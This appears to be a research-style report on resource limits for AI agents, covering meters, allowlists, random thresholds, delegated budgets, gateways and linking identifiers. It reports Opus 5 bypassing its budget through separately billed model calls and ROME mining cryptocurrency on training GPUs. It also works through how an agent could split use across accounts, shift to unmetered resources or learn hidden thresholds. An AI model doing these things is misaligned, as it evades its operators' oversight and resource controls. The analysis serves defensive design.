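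Meng and colleagues billed the research agent's own thinking separately from its budget. In one run, Opus 5 used this separately billed access to call other models, outside both the budget and the rule that allowed it only one model as a source of training data. It made 15 successful requests, using about 102,000 tokens worth roughly $0.06 at list prices, and its budget balance did not change.

A second AI agent caught this by following each run in real time and reporting unusual behaviour to the researchers. They stopped the run before Opus 5 submitted anything and excluded it from their results.

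The requests cost only six cents, but the budget meter would have shown no change even if they had cost $500. Its readings were accurate for the services it covered, so checking them more carefully would not have revealed the problem. The monitor could find the problem because it tracked the agent's actions.

Meng and colleagues report this one incident alongside 41 runs, and they stopped it too early to know whether Opus 5 would have used the extra models for its research. The incident began shortly after the run started, so running out of money did not cause it.

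### Diverted GPUs during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model designed to carry out long tasks with software tools. During trial-and-error training, ROME used some of its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its tasks did not require it.

The developers learned of the problem when the cloud provider's firewall flagged suspicious network traffic. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's own actions. They later created training examples of safe behaviour, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also added tighter restrictions.

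*Let It Flow* mentions no resource budget for the agent, so the mining was not an attempt to stay below a threshold. But a meter that counted the GPUs assigned to training would have shown the same number whether they were training the model or mining, although slower training would eventually have increased the bill. Mining also turns computing into money, which an agent can save without being noticed by an operator who meters only GPU-hours.

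### Why banning one substitute leads to the next

An operator who discovers that an AI is using unmeasured CPUs could ban them, but Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this may not be enough. If designers add a penalty meant to rule out an AI's preferred option, the AI may next choose the most similar option that escapes the penalty.

In Arbital's example, an AI that maximises human happiness starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, and it turns to cocaine. They extend the penalty to all drugs on the prohibited list, and it considers researching a new drug. After further corrections, it considers paying people to administer heroin, and later running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to find another option.

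The argument has three preconditions:

- The AI searches for options by their consequences, or in some other way that favours a close substitute for the same reason it favoured the original.
- The domain is too rich for the designers to describe every relevant neighbour of the banned option. In noughts and crosses they could check every square, but they can't list every chemical that has an effect like heroin's.
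- The designers can't specify exactly what they want. A chess program needs no endless series of corrections, because its designers can state exactly what counts as a win.

A planner that ranks resources by net value meets the first condition. The second depends on where the agent works, since an operator can list everything available inside a sealed test environment but not on the internet. The third is less clear for a footprint rule. The operator has to define only the computing done for the agent, not everything that people value, but even that is difficult when other services do some of that computing.

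In the worked example, CPUs cost 0.6 for a GPU-hour's worth of work. Suppose the next two substitutes cost 0.7 and 0.9. Banning CPUs reduces the agent's work from 278 GPU-hours' worth to 204, and banning the next substitute as well reduces it to about 123. Once no substitute costs less than 1, the agent stays at 100. A finite list of bans can therefore succeed if the agent's options stay the same, but it fails if the agent keeps discovering cheap substitutes faster than the operator can ban them.

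In the comments on the article, Paul Christiano broadly agreed with the argument but doubted that the problem would matter much in practice. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build an AI to maximise X while ruling out bad solutions with an improvised penalty, because such a design "looks totally doomed" and would probably be unworkable for many other reasons. He argued that people who want something they can't define explicitly will have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. The article's author replied that even systems designed to do what people approve of would probably, at some point, search for the maximum of something over a rich set of options.

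Christiano was discussing designs for safe advanced AI, where his objection is strongest. But people do build ordinary optimisers, such as RoboPhD, with an explicit score and an added penalty. A stop rule attached to such a system has the same problem, even if nobody would design a highly capable AI that way.

The AI could also learn the general rule behind the bans. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, then a blue one after its owner forbids breaking white ones, and so on. It would be better for the robot to infer that it shouldn't break any vases. The post discusses how far an AI could generalise like this, including whether a few examples about vases, cats and paintings could teach it not to imprison children.

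A commenter on the post argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that generalise, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with exceptions for certain colours. Another replied that this helps only if the rule people want is the simpler one. That objection also applies to resource bans. If the operator bans each resource after noticing its use, "avoid uncounted resources" and "avoid resources whose use the operator will notice" both fit all the examples. An agent that learned the second rule would look for resources whose use is harder to notice.

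### Allowlists

Arbital recommends that designers let an AI use only strategies they have approved, rather than any strategy they have not banned. For resources, this means listing the machines, accounts and services the AI may use and blocking everything else.

If the operator uses a list of bans, the agent can use any resource the operator forgot to include, and nobody may notice. With an allowlist, the agent can't use a forgotten resource, and the operator will probably find out when a legitimate task fails. As long as the restriction works, the operator of an allowlist doesn't have to predict what a more capable agent will discover.

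Meng and colleagues tested one such restriction in a run where the agent's temporary machines could connect only to the platform's services and to sites that supply standard software. Early in the run, the agent tried to connect one of its tests to a model service of its own, but the restrictions blocked the connection.

The allowlist does not seem to have reduced performance much. The agent could change only the training data, and its final system succeeded on seven fewer of 267 attempts than the original. In a comparable run with network access, the final system succeeded on five fewer. There was only one run of each kind, with little room for improvement in either, so these results provide almost no evidence about tasks that need the open internet.

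Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that strict allowlists are most useful when an operator can't meter an agent's resources well. They find that employers should restrict outside activities most when the work they want is hard to measure and reward. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to do the job.

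Even with an allowlist, an agent may be able to get a great deal of computing done on its behalf if one approved entry is a service that will run any program. A site that only serves files is much safer to approve. The list also has to cover every route to a resource. Meng and colleagues' permissions controlled which models an agent could reach through their services, but the requests in the bypass did not go through those services.

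### Can one index cover every resource?

The operator could also combine resources into a single number. Let rᵢ be the agent's use of resource i and wᵢ its weight. The trigger fires when

I = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

exceeds a limit T. The agent then gains nothing by moving from GPUs to CPUs if the weights reflect what the operator cares about. In the example, that is the amount of work, so a GPU-hour should have a weight of 1 and a CPU-hour 0.5. With a limit of 100, the agent uses 100 GPU-hours and no CPUs.

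If the operator gives CPUs a weight of only 0.1, the agent's best plan is to use 61 GPU-hours and 390 CPU-hours. The index then reads 100, but the agent does 256 GPU-hours' worth of work.

How far the footprint can exceed the limit depends on the worst error in the weights. Let hᵢ be what one unit of resource i really adds to the footprint, so that F = h₁r₁ + … + hₙrₙ. Whatever mixture the agent chooses, an index at or below T guarantees that

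F ≤ T × max(hᵢ/wᵢ).

For CPUs the ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5, so the agent could do at most 500 GPU-hours' worth of work. It stops at 256 because it still incurs a penalty for using CPU-hours.

Correct weights can also become wrong. Suppose the operator sets the CPU weight at 0.5, and the agent then finds a method that gets 0.8 GPU-hours' worth of work out of each CPU-hour. It would switch entirely to CPUs and do 160 GPU-hours' worth of work in 200 CPU-hours, which count as only 100 on the index. The operator may not know that the weight needs changing, because the agent made the discovery.

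Measuring resource use in money combines different resources into one number, with each weighted by its price. Borthwick's cost target, for example, combined spending on nine language models into a single dollar figure. But even accurate prices may be the wrong weights for safety, because they reflect what a resource costs to buy. A free service has a weight of zero, however much an agent can do with it.

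Setting a separate limit for each resource avoids the need to compare them. Borthwick suggests that his score could include a second penalty for average time, with its own threshold. But each limit gives the agent another allowance to use up. With limits of 100 GPU-hours and 50 CPU-hours, the example agent would use both in full and do 125 GPU-hours' worth of work.

Neither design limits the use of a resource that nobody listed. Such a resource has zero weight in the index, so the ratio hᵢ/wᵢ has no upper limit and the guarantee no longer holds. An allowlist can restore the guarantee by blocking every resource that has no weight. The operator then has to estimate weights only for approved resources, and a cautious operator can set the uncertain ones too high, which would stop some harmless work.

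## Graded throttles, prices, and random or hidden thresholds

Most of the triggers discussed so far stop the agent when a reading passes a threshold the agent knows. An operator could keep the same meter but slow the agent gradually, charge it for each hour, or hide the threshold. Each change affects what the agent can gain from extra accounts, well-timed use and unmetered resources.

### Charges that grow steeper with use

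A throttle delays the agent, so it works like a charge. Suppose the delay lowers the agent's payoff by x²/100 when it uses x GPU-hours a day on one account. The example agent then maximises 20√x − 0.5x − x²/100 by using about 48 GPU-hours a day.

This rule has no special reading for agents to cluster at, so their readings show differences in demand that a cutoff would hide. The example agent uses 48 hours, while one that values computing half as highly uses 25.

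Borthwick had another reason to prefer a gradual penalty in RoboPhD. He worried that if a small overrun caused a catastrophic drop in score, the optimiser would become too conservative to use its full budget.

An agent can avoid most of the graded charge by splitting its use across accounts. Using 100 hours on one account costs 100, but using 50 hours on each of two accounts costs 25 + 25 = 50. In general, X hours divided evenly among n accounts cost X²/(100n), which approaches zero as n grows.

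| Accounts | GPU-hours a day | Total charge | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 22.6 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 70 | 24.3 | 107.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 25.0 | 125.0 |
| 10 | 154 | 23.6 | 147.5 |
| 100 | 315 | 9.9 | 187.5 |

A second account is worth about 16 a day, half as much as under the cutoff. But here every further account reduces the charge, while under the cutoff the agent gains nothing from a fifth.

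The same arithmetic applies to days. A 100-hour job costs 100 if the agent does it in one day and 10 if it spreads the job over ten days. This pricing suits an operator who worries about bursts but rewards slow accumulation. The agent can also halve the charge for a burst by starting it shortly before midnight.

If the agent can use CPUs, it adds GPU-hours only until the next one costs more than 0.6, the price of the same work on CPUs. It stops at 5 GPU-hours and does another 273 GPU-hours' worth of work on CPUs, for a total of 278. The total is the same as under the cutoff, but the meter reads 5 GPU-hours instead of 100.

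### Ethereum's charge for memory

Ethereum, a public network of computers that runs small programs, provides a working example of such a charge. Programs pay for their operations in a unit called gas. Ethereum's *Proposals to adjust memory gas costs* describes a rule under which a program that uses L chunks of memory, each of 32 bytes, pays about

3L + L²/512.

The charge restarts from zero whenever a program calls another program or itself, which creates an incentive to split work across calls. To limit this incentive, each call can pass on at most 63/64 of the remaining gas, so a long chain of calls eventually runs out.

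This makes splitting less effective but doesn't prevent it. A program with 30 million gas can fill about 3.9 megabytes in a single call. It can fill 23.6 megabytes by splitting the memory equally among 88 nested calls, and about 26.9 megabytes by using 166 calls and putting more memory in the outer ones. Ordinary programs make few nested calls, so the rule restricts them more than it restricts attackers. According to the Ethereum document, the mechanism "has weird dynamics and is dumb".

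Another objection raised there is to charging for memory at all. Using spare memory does the network no harm, so the network needs a maximum but gains nothing if a program uses 10 per cent of that maximum instead of 90. Similarly, for an operator choosing a footprint rule, a charge makes sense if every extra hour of use does some harm, and a cap makes sense if only large totals do.

### A flat price with a cap on the total

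A linear charge gives no advantage to splitting usage into smaller pieces, but it needs a hard cap on the pooled total to set a ceiling. Category Labs' *MIP-3* (2025) specifies this combination for Monad, a network that runs the same kind of programs as Ethereum. Memory costs half a unit of gas per 32 bytes, and all the nested calls in a transaction share 8 megabytes. Each new call can use only what the calls above it have left, so splitting work across calls doesn't provide more memory. The cap is well above the use Category Labs found in past transactions, which averaged about 2 kilobytes and reached a maximum of about 2 megabytes.

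Cooper and Zhou (2025) drafted a similar rule for Ethereum in *EIP-7923*, with a charge of 100 gas for each 4,096-byte page and a limit of 64 megabytes per transaction. They point out that under the quadratic charge, finding the most memory a transaction can use means solving an optimisation problem. A limit on the whole transaction sets that maximum directly, and it stays the same if Ethereum later allows deeper nesting.

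Cooper and Zhou's draft makes the first page in each call free. A program would save nothing by splitting its work into extra calls to get more free pages, because making a call already costs about 100 gas.

Both designs can pool memory because the network starts all nested calls and can match each one to its transaction. The example agent's operator, however, may not know which accounts belong together.

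Suppose the operator does know, and combines a charge of 0.5 an hour with a pooled cap of 100 hours a day. The charge alone keeps the example agent at 100 hours, so it would gain nothing from a higher cap. The cap limits an agent that values its work more highly and would otherwise use more than 100 hours despite the charge.

The charge removes the example agent's reason to get round the cap but gives it a reason to get round the meter, because an unmetered GPU-hour avoids both the charge and the cap. The agent would still pay up to 1 for such an hour. If the agent can use CPUs, combining the charge with the cap works less well than the cap alone. Under the cap alone, the agent uses 100 GPU-hours and 356 CPU-hours. With the charge added, it moves all its work to CPUs, where the operator can't see it. To prevent this, the operator has to keep the charge below 0.1, the extra cost of doing a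 GPU-hour's work on CPUs.

A flat price is the same at every hour, so the agent can't reduce it by timing its work around midnight. The cap still needs a time window and has that window's weaknesses. The charge can also limit lifetime use if the agent pays it from a fund that nobody refills. At a price of 0.5 per hour, a fund of 1,500 would limit the agent to 3,000 hours, unless it could earn more money.

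Pricing resource use restrains an agent only if the agent's objective counts the charge. If the operator pays the bill and judges the agent only by its results, the agent has no reason to economise.

### Guessing at a random threshold

An operator might instead make the threshold unpredictable, hoping that the agent will leave a wide margin. In a simple case, each hour is worth 1 to the agent, and a stop forfeits everything it has done that day. The operator draws a new threshold every day, with all values between 50 and 150 equally likely. For any plan x in that range, the agent's expected value is

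x(150 − x)/100.

The number of hours used multiplied by the chance of not being stopped is highest at 75 hours, where it equals 56.25 and the agent has a 25 per cent chance of being stopped. Under a known threshold of 100 hours, the average of the random one, the agent could safely use all 100.

So the random threshold reduces planned use by a quarter. A known threshold of 75 hours would reduce it just as much without ever stopping the agent, which would then finish 75 hours' worth of work instead of an average of 56.25. Against a single agent that cares only about expected value, a lower known threshold can achieve everything a random one can.

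More randomness doesn't always make the agent more careful. Suppose the threshold lies between 100 − w and 100 + w. If w is 10, the agent uses 90 hours and takes no risk. It stays at the bottom of the range until w reaches about 33, when it uses 67 hours. Beyond that, avoiding all risk would mean giving up too many hours, so the agent accepts some chance of being stopped. It plans to use 75 hours at w = 50 and 100 hours again at w = 100, where it has an even chance of being stopped.

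The margin also depends on how much work the agent loses when it is stopped. If it loses a fraction f of the day's work, its best plan with the original range is to use 150/(1 + f) hours. An agent that would lose half its work plans to use 100 hours, and one that would lose nothing works until it is stopped.

Unmetered resources can make the meter readings misleading. Suppose the agent finds y unmetered hours a day, and a stop also forfeits the work done in those hours. The agent then has more to lose, so it cuts its planned metered use to (150 − y)/2. With 50 unmetered hours, it uses only 50 metered hours and is never stopped. Its total use has risen from 75 hours to 100, but an operator who saw only the meter would think it had become more careful.

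### Finding a secret threshold by trial

If the operator keeps the same secret threshold every day, the agent can find it. A stop that takes effect immediately reveals the threshold, because the agent knows how many hours it had used. If all accounts share the threshold, one copy of the agent can trigger the stop and the others can learn the threshold from its log.

A meter that updates only at midnight reveals less, since the agent learns only whether it went over. The agent can still test the middle of the remaining range each day, which narrows a range of 100 hours to less than one hour after seven days. Suppose the agent loses one day's work each time it is stopped, and the project lasts 60 days. Even if it got nothing from the first seven days, it would average about 99.6 hours a day for the rest, for a total of about 5,280 hours. If the threshold were redrawn every day, the agent's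 best plan would be to aim for 75 hours a day, for an expected total of 3,375 hours over the 60 days.

Redrawing the threshold each day keeps the agent from learning tomorrow's value in advance, but the agent can still learn how likely each value is. It then faces the same problem as a seller setting a price. A seller who asks a price x earns x if the buyer is willing to pay that much and nothing otherwise, just as the agent keeps x hours' worth of work only if the threshold is at least x.

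Kleinberg and Leighton's paper, which won the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, began the study of how sellers can learn such prices from experience. They measured a seller's regret, which is how much less revenue the seller earns in total than by always charging the best single price. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) reports their result for buyers whose limits come independently from one fixed, unknown distribution. No method can make regret over N buyers grow more slowly than √N, but under some assumptions about demand, one method's regret grows only slightly faster.

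With a hundred times as many trials, total regret therefore grows only a little over tenfold, and the shortfall per trial falls to roughly a tenth. An agent with many days or many copies could learn to use about 75 hours without knowing in advance that the threshold lay between 50 and 150.

### Copies that insure one another

If the operator draws a separate random threshold for each account, an agent can improve its odds of finishing a job by running copies on several accounts. Suppose a job takes 120 hours, must run entirely on one account, and has a 30 per cent chance of finishing before it is stopped. If ten copies attempt it on ten accounts, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The operator may have set the thresholds to prevent this kind of job.

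Running copies can also lead a cautious agent to take more risk. Suppose the agent values a total result of z at √z, so it would accept a lower average result to reduce risk. Working alone, it uses 50 hours, which is always safe. With 100 copies, each on its own account, the results add together and the total is much more predictable. If each copy uses 75 hours, the total averages 5,625, with a standard deviation of only about 325. The agent therefore does best using close to 75 hours per copy, almost half again as much as it would use alone.

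The operator could remove this insurance by drawing one threshold for all the agent's accounts, but it would have to know which accounts those are. Drawing one threshold a day that applies to every customer avoids that problem but makes scouting worthwhile. If stops are immediate, one copy can run until it is cut off, and the rest can then stop just short of the same point.

### What employers gain from hiding the rules

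The idea that uncertainty discourages gaming goes back to at least 1830, when Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study a whole subject if they didn't know which part the examination would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when an employer benefits from creating such uncertainty.

In a model by Ederer and colleagues, a worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome. The employer wants balanced effort but can pay only for measured performance, at a fixed rate for each task. If the worker knows the rates, he can put all his effort into the task that pays more relative to its difficulty. Ederer and colleagues prove that offering a choice of such contracts cannot make both types of worker work on both tasks. Each type would have to choose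 the contract that pays more for his harder task, but that contract is even more attractive to the other type, who finds the same task easy.

The employer can instead commit to a coin toss. One task will pay a rate β and the other kβ, where k is less than 1, and the worker chooses his effort before learning which is which. If he works only on the easy task, he risks being paid mainly for the other. When he does some of both, the gap between his two efforts is

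ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where r measures how much he dislikes risk. For example, let λ be 1.2, k be 0.5 and β be 1. With r = 4, he puts 0.46 units of effort into the easy task and 0.18 into the harder one. Doubling r changes these to 0.39 and 0.25. If r is below about 1.6, he ignores the harder task, as he would if he knew the rates.

The coin toss exposes the worker to risk, and the employer has to pay more to compensate. Ederer and colleagues show that opacity can be worthwhile only if the worker has private information about which task is easier, he is sufficiently averse to risk, and the employer's need for balance outweighs his preference between the tasks. Those conditions do not guarantee that it pays. It does when the employer values balance enough and one of the following also holds:

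- The worker's preference between the tasks is slight.
- The worker is extremely averse to risk and the errors in measuring performance are correspondingly small.
- Those errors are very small, or nearly the same for both tasks.

The result also holds only if contracts must be simple. If the employer could use arbitrarily complicated formulas, some formula without a coin toss would give the worker the same incentives for less money.

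An operator limiting an agent's footprint could toss a coin after each day's work to decide whether to charge for GPU-hours or CPU-hours. With a charge of 0.4, the example agent expects to pay 0.2 per hour for either. On average, a GPU-hour then costs it 0.7 and the same work on CPUs costs 1, so it uses 204 GPU-hours and no CPUs. If it knew that the 0.4 charge applied only to GPUs, it would switch to CPUs and do 278 GPU-hours' worth of work there.

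The coin toss helps here because it covers both resources. A known charge of 0.2 on each would have the same effect, since this agent cares only about expected value. Tossing a coin may still save money if the operator can choose which meter to run. But the benefit that Ederer and colleagues identify requires an agent that dislikes risk. An AI trained to maximise its average score has no obvious reason to dislike risk in that score, and an agent that does can reduce the risk with independently tested copies. Neither version of the coin toss covers a resource the operator has not listed.

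### A stop that becomes gradually more likely

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study a setting closer to a stop rule. A decision-maker, such as a university, accepts or rejects applicants based on a score that they can change by spending money or effort, without becoming better qualified.

In one of their examples, half the applicants are unqualified and score 1, and the other half are qualified and score 2. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. If the university accepts only applicants who score 2, everyone gets a 2 and accuracy is 50 per cent, the best any fixed rule can achieve. But if it accepts every 2 and half of the 1s, raising a score adds only 0.5 to the chance of acceptance. That gain only offsets the cost, so nobody benefits from raising their score, and accuracy rises to 75 per cent.

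Braverman and Garg prove that this works more generally. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their scores, and show that at least one rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to change their score. The proof covers a single score and "simple" costs, which means that costs are never negative, lowering a score is free, and changing a score directly costs no more than changing it in stages.

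Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance can't rise between two scores by more than the cost of moving between them. The same reasoning limits how quickly the probability of a stop can rise with metered use if the example agent is to have no reason to hide its use. If a stop costs the agent 150 and moving a GPU-hour's work to CPUs costs an extra 0.1, the probability can rise by at most 0.1/150, or 1 in 1,500, for each metered hour. The operator could stay within this limit by drawing the threshold uniformly between 0 and 1,500 hours. The agent would then treat each hour as if it carried a charge of 0.1 and use 278 GPU-hours, with an 18.5 per cent chance of being stopped each day. An actual charge of 0.1 per hour would lead to the same use with no risk of a stop.

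Extra accounts are harder to discourage, because an AI system can hide many hours of use in a single one. If another account costs 10 and can hide any amount of use, the probability of a stop at any two readings can differ by at most 10/150, or 6.7 percentage points. If accounts are free, the probability has to be the same for every reading, so the meter has no effect.

The decision-maker also has a reason to abandon the random rule. In the university example, once applicants stop changing their scores, the university could reach perfect accuracy by accepting only the 2s. Applicants who expected this would start changing their scores again. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule more accurate than the best fixed one has this weakness unless the decision-maker is committed to the random rule. A footprint operator would face the same temptation once agents stopped hiding their use,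 because the readings would accurately show which agents were above 100 hours. Software that the operator could not easily override might commit the operator to the random rule.

The employer in Ederer and colleagues' model doesn't need as much commitment. The outcome is the same if the employer chooses the odds while the worker is choosing his effort. If the employer picks the pay formula after seeing the worker's performance, the incentive to balance effort is even stronger, because concentrating on one task makes the employer more likely to choose the formula that pays more for the other.

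Braverman and Garg suggest making the measurement itself noisier, because it is easier to commit to not having information than to ignoring it. In one of their examples, a fixed rule is more accurate with noisy scores than any fixed rule is with exact ones. For a footprint rule, this would mean using a less precise meter, which would make a careful agent leave a wider margin. But if each account's errors are independent, copies of the agent can insure one another against them too.

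They argue that keeping the rule secret is not a practical defence, because some information is bound to leak over time and people increasingly expect such rules to be open.

### The limit that RoboPhD did not know about

Hiding a limit can also make a system break it when it would have complied if told. One of RoboPhD's program-writing sessions hit its 60-minute limit and crashed the run. The model was not gaming the limit, because Borthwick had not yet told it about the limit. Sessions were much shorter after he did.

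The crash illustrates the difference between hiding a threshold's value and hiding its existence. The agent facing a random threshold between 50 and 150 left a margin because it knew the range. A system that doesn't know a limit exists has no reason to leave a margin, so the limit can't make it more careful until it has been stopped once.

Innocent breaches also make each stop weaker evidence of a serious breach. Suppose one agent in a hundred far exceeds the footprint the operator intended and always sets off the trigger. With a known threshold and a fairly accurate meter, a careful agent had about a 0.7 per cent chance of being stopped, so about 59 per cent of stops would involve agents that far exceed the intended footprint. With the random threshold, an ordinary agent's best plan carries a 25 per cent chance of a stop, and that share falls to about 4 per cent.

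## Adding up use at its source and checking the record

Random and graded thresholds use the same readings as a fixed one, so they do little about hours recorded under another name. An operator can also change what the meter adds up, or check the finished record for signs that somebody has evaded the meter.

### One limit for each owner

The simplest change is to pool use by the person or organisation responsible. If A is the set of all accounts that one owner controls, the trigger fires when

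Σ m(a, d) > 100, summed over every account a in A.

The example agent's four accounts now share 100 GPU-hours, so it gains nothing from opening the other three.

Pooling also makes an owner's agents compete for the allowance. Suppose an owner runs two copies of the example agent on unrelated tasks. If each uses 50 hours, the net value is about 116 each, or 233 in total. If one uses all 100 hours, the total is only 150. But a copy that optimizes only for its own task does best by starting early and using all 100 hours. So the owner has to divide the allowance among its agents, and each agent has to divide its share among any sub-agents.

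### Budgets that sub-agents draw from their parent

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose rules for this division. A contract states an agent's task, what counts as success, and how much the agent may use of each resource, such as tokens, web searches or dollars. An agent that delegates part of its task issues smaller contracts, and their budgets may add up to no more than its own:

R₁ + … + Rₖ ≤ R(parent).

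This inequality alone doesn't limit the agents' total use. Suppose the example agent uses its 100 hours and also gives a sub-agent a budget of 100, and the sub-agent does the same. Every budget is within its parent's, yet a chain of ten agents can use 1,000 hours. Ye and Tan's second condition prevents this by requiring that all the agents together consume no more than the whole system's budget. An operator can get the same result by subtracting each delegated hour from what the parent may still use. If the agent gives 30 hours to one sub-agent and 20 to another, it keeps 50, and the total stays at 100 however many sub-agents those two create.

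When a sub-agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a shared pool. The operator has to be careful about what counts as finished, because an agent may create child agents that outlive it, as Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. If the parent's whole budget returned to the pool while a child was still using part of it, the operator would allocate the same hours twice.

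Ye and Tan were concerned with accidents rather than evasion. Their opening example is a team of four research agents with no budget or stop conditions. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. Under a contract, a monitor outside the agents would halt them whether or not they cooperated. But the monitor checks only after each action, because providers report a call's full token use only once it is complete, so a single large call can still exceed the budget.

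Something similar happened in one of Ye and Tan's tests, where three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics with at most 100,000 tokens per topic. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule, but that result covers only the budgets handed out. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. If the three budgets had added up to the full 100,000 and the other two agents had spent theirs, the total would have been 116,000.

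In another test, on 70 programming problems, contracts reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The token budget probably had little to do with the reduction, because it was set at 50,000. Use under the contract had a standard deviation of only about 3,200, so few runs can have come near the budget. The contract also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six and told the agents how much they had used.

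### Reserving the worst case first

Foster argues that killing a program after it exceeds a limit may be too late when the program is an agent, because it may already have spent the money or done something irreversible. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that acts earlier. Every call to a model or tool has to pass through a Gateway, a program the operator controls. The operator's platform holds the credentials for the services behind the Gateway, so the agent has no access of its own.

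Before a call to a model, the Gateway adds the length of the request to the longest reply it will allow, and reserves that many tokens. It then sends the call. When the usage record comes back, the Gateway books the actual use and releases the rest of the reservation. Finally, it checks the result before passing it to the agent. At every moment

H = S + P + A,

where H is the cap for the run, S is what the agent has used, P is what the Gateway has reserved for unsettled calls, and A is what remains. As long as the provider enforces the maximum length of replies, no call costs more than its reservation, so S cannot exceed H.

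Suppose the example agent has used 85 of its 100 GPU-hours and tries to start a job that could use up to 20 more. A monitor like Ye and Tan's would let the job run and then stop the agent, which might have used 105 GPU-hours by that point. A Gateway would block the job, even if it would have used only 10.

The Gateway also uses reservations to handle meter failures. If it does not learn how much a call used, it keeps the whole reservation in P and can block further calls until it finds out. A missing reading therefore counts as the largest possible one, so an agent gains nothing by suppressing it. If a usage record exceeds its reservation, the Gateway ends the run. A fault in the provider's records also holds up honest agents, so the operator loses some work.

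Chen and colleagues also guard against budget resets. Before a run, the operator's software divides the task into fixed subtasks and grants each a token budget only once, so an agent can't get a new budget by retrying a subtask, restarting or changing its name. Interrupted subtasks can draw on a recovery pool of 10 per cent of the cap, with at most three attempts in the whole run. These guarantees cover a single run, so the operator still has to limit how many runs an agent can start.

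### Tests against inflated token use

Chen and colleagues built the Gateway to stop outside attackers from making an agent waste tokens by planting text in the documents, databases or error messages it reads. The agent in their tests is not trying to evade anything, and their threat model excludes any bypass of the Gateway.

They tested the framework on 127 tasks, nearly all of them customer service for airlines, shops, telecoms companies and banks. They compared it with an agent that divided tasks into subtasks in the same way but had no budgets or Gateway. Without an attack, the model Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded on 76 per cent of tasks with both and used almost the same number of tokens. The table shows its results at the highest intensity of each attack.

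| Attack | Average tokens without the framework | Reduction with the framework | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | 76.9% | −3 points |
| Added text that stays in the agent's context | 274,700 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | +5 points |

The changes of 3 and 5 points amount to only four to six tasks and could be chance. The drop of 14 points, from 57 to 43 per cent, is harder to attribute to chance. The framework depends heavily on its recovery pool. Across all intensities, success rates under the three attacks were between 55 and 64 per cent with the pool, and between 21 and 31 per cent without it.

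The Gateway also limits the size of tool results, so the budgets may account for little of the largest saving. The tests do not separate the two effects. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, showed a similar pattern, with a reduction of about 74 per cent for oversized results and much smaller reductions for the other attacks.

None of this measures how well the Gateway would stop an agent that tried to exceed its budget. One clear advantage against such an agent is that the Gateway deducts every model call from the same ledger, including calls like the separately billed ones that Opus 5 used to get around its budget in RSIGym.

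Chen and colleagues set budgets by using earlier runs without attacks to estimate what a subtask needs, starting from the 95th percentile of demand. This method suits the threat they address better than it suits evasion, because an agent that expected it could use more than it needed during those runs and receive a larger budget afterwards.

### Identifiers that link accounts

A gateway covers only the services behind it. To add up use across several companies, each company needs a way to tell when two accounts serve the same agent or owner.

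*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends this to sub-agents, so that an ID could link a sub-agent's activities to the agent that created it. It compares these IDs to the process IDs that let an operating system restrict what a program uses. The access tokens that many web services rely on today cannot link an agent's activity across services, because each token works for only one.

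*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a token that records which tasks a user has authorised an agent to do. The paper also distinguishes local identifiers, which mean something only within one provider's domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving each sub-agent its own ID and a verifiable link back to its parent. An operator would need that link to enforce delegated budgets across companies.

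Weaker labels group too many users together. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that a model hash, a short fingerprint of the model, is the same for every agent from the same release, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A limit attached to the hash would apply to the combined use of every customer who runs that model.

These schemes are not ready to support a strict limit. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes them as early-stage, with unsolved problems of cost, integration and tamper resistance. So an operator has to decide what to do with an unlinked account.

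If each unlinked account gets the ordinary 100 hours, the rule is a per-account limit again, and the agent gains by leaving its identifier off. With an allowance of 5 hours, the agent would have to open 20 accounts to get another 100 hours, which deters it only if accounts cost something. The operator could refuse service to unlinked accounts, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that this is harder for companies that also serve ordinary software. The operator could also put all unlinked accounts into one pool with a single limit. Opening more accounts would then gain nothing, but the example agent could still take the pool's 100 hours on top of its own, gain 32.8 a day, and crowd out everyone else in the pool.

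Identifiers solve the Sybil problem only if someone trustworthy issues them. Even then, the agent has a reason to persuade someone with an unused allowance to run its work.

If an agent keeps the same identifier across companies, those companies can also use it to track the agent's user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and the people behind them. A footprint rule needs less information than most uses of an ID. Each provider could send a central registry a code for the owner and a daily total, without describing the jobs. The registry's records would still show when each business is busy, which would make the registry attractive to attackers too.

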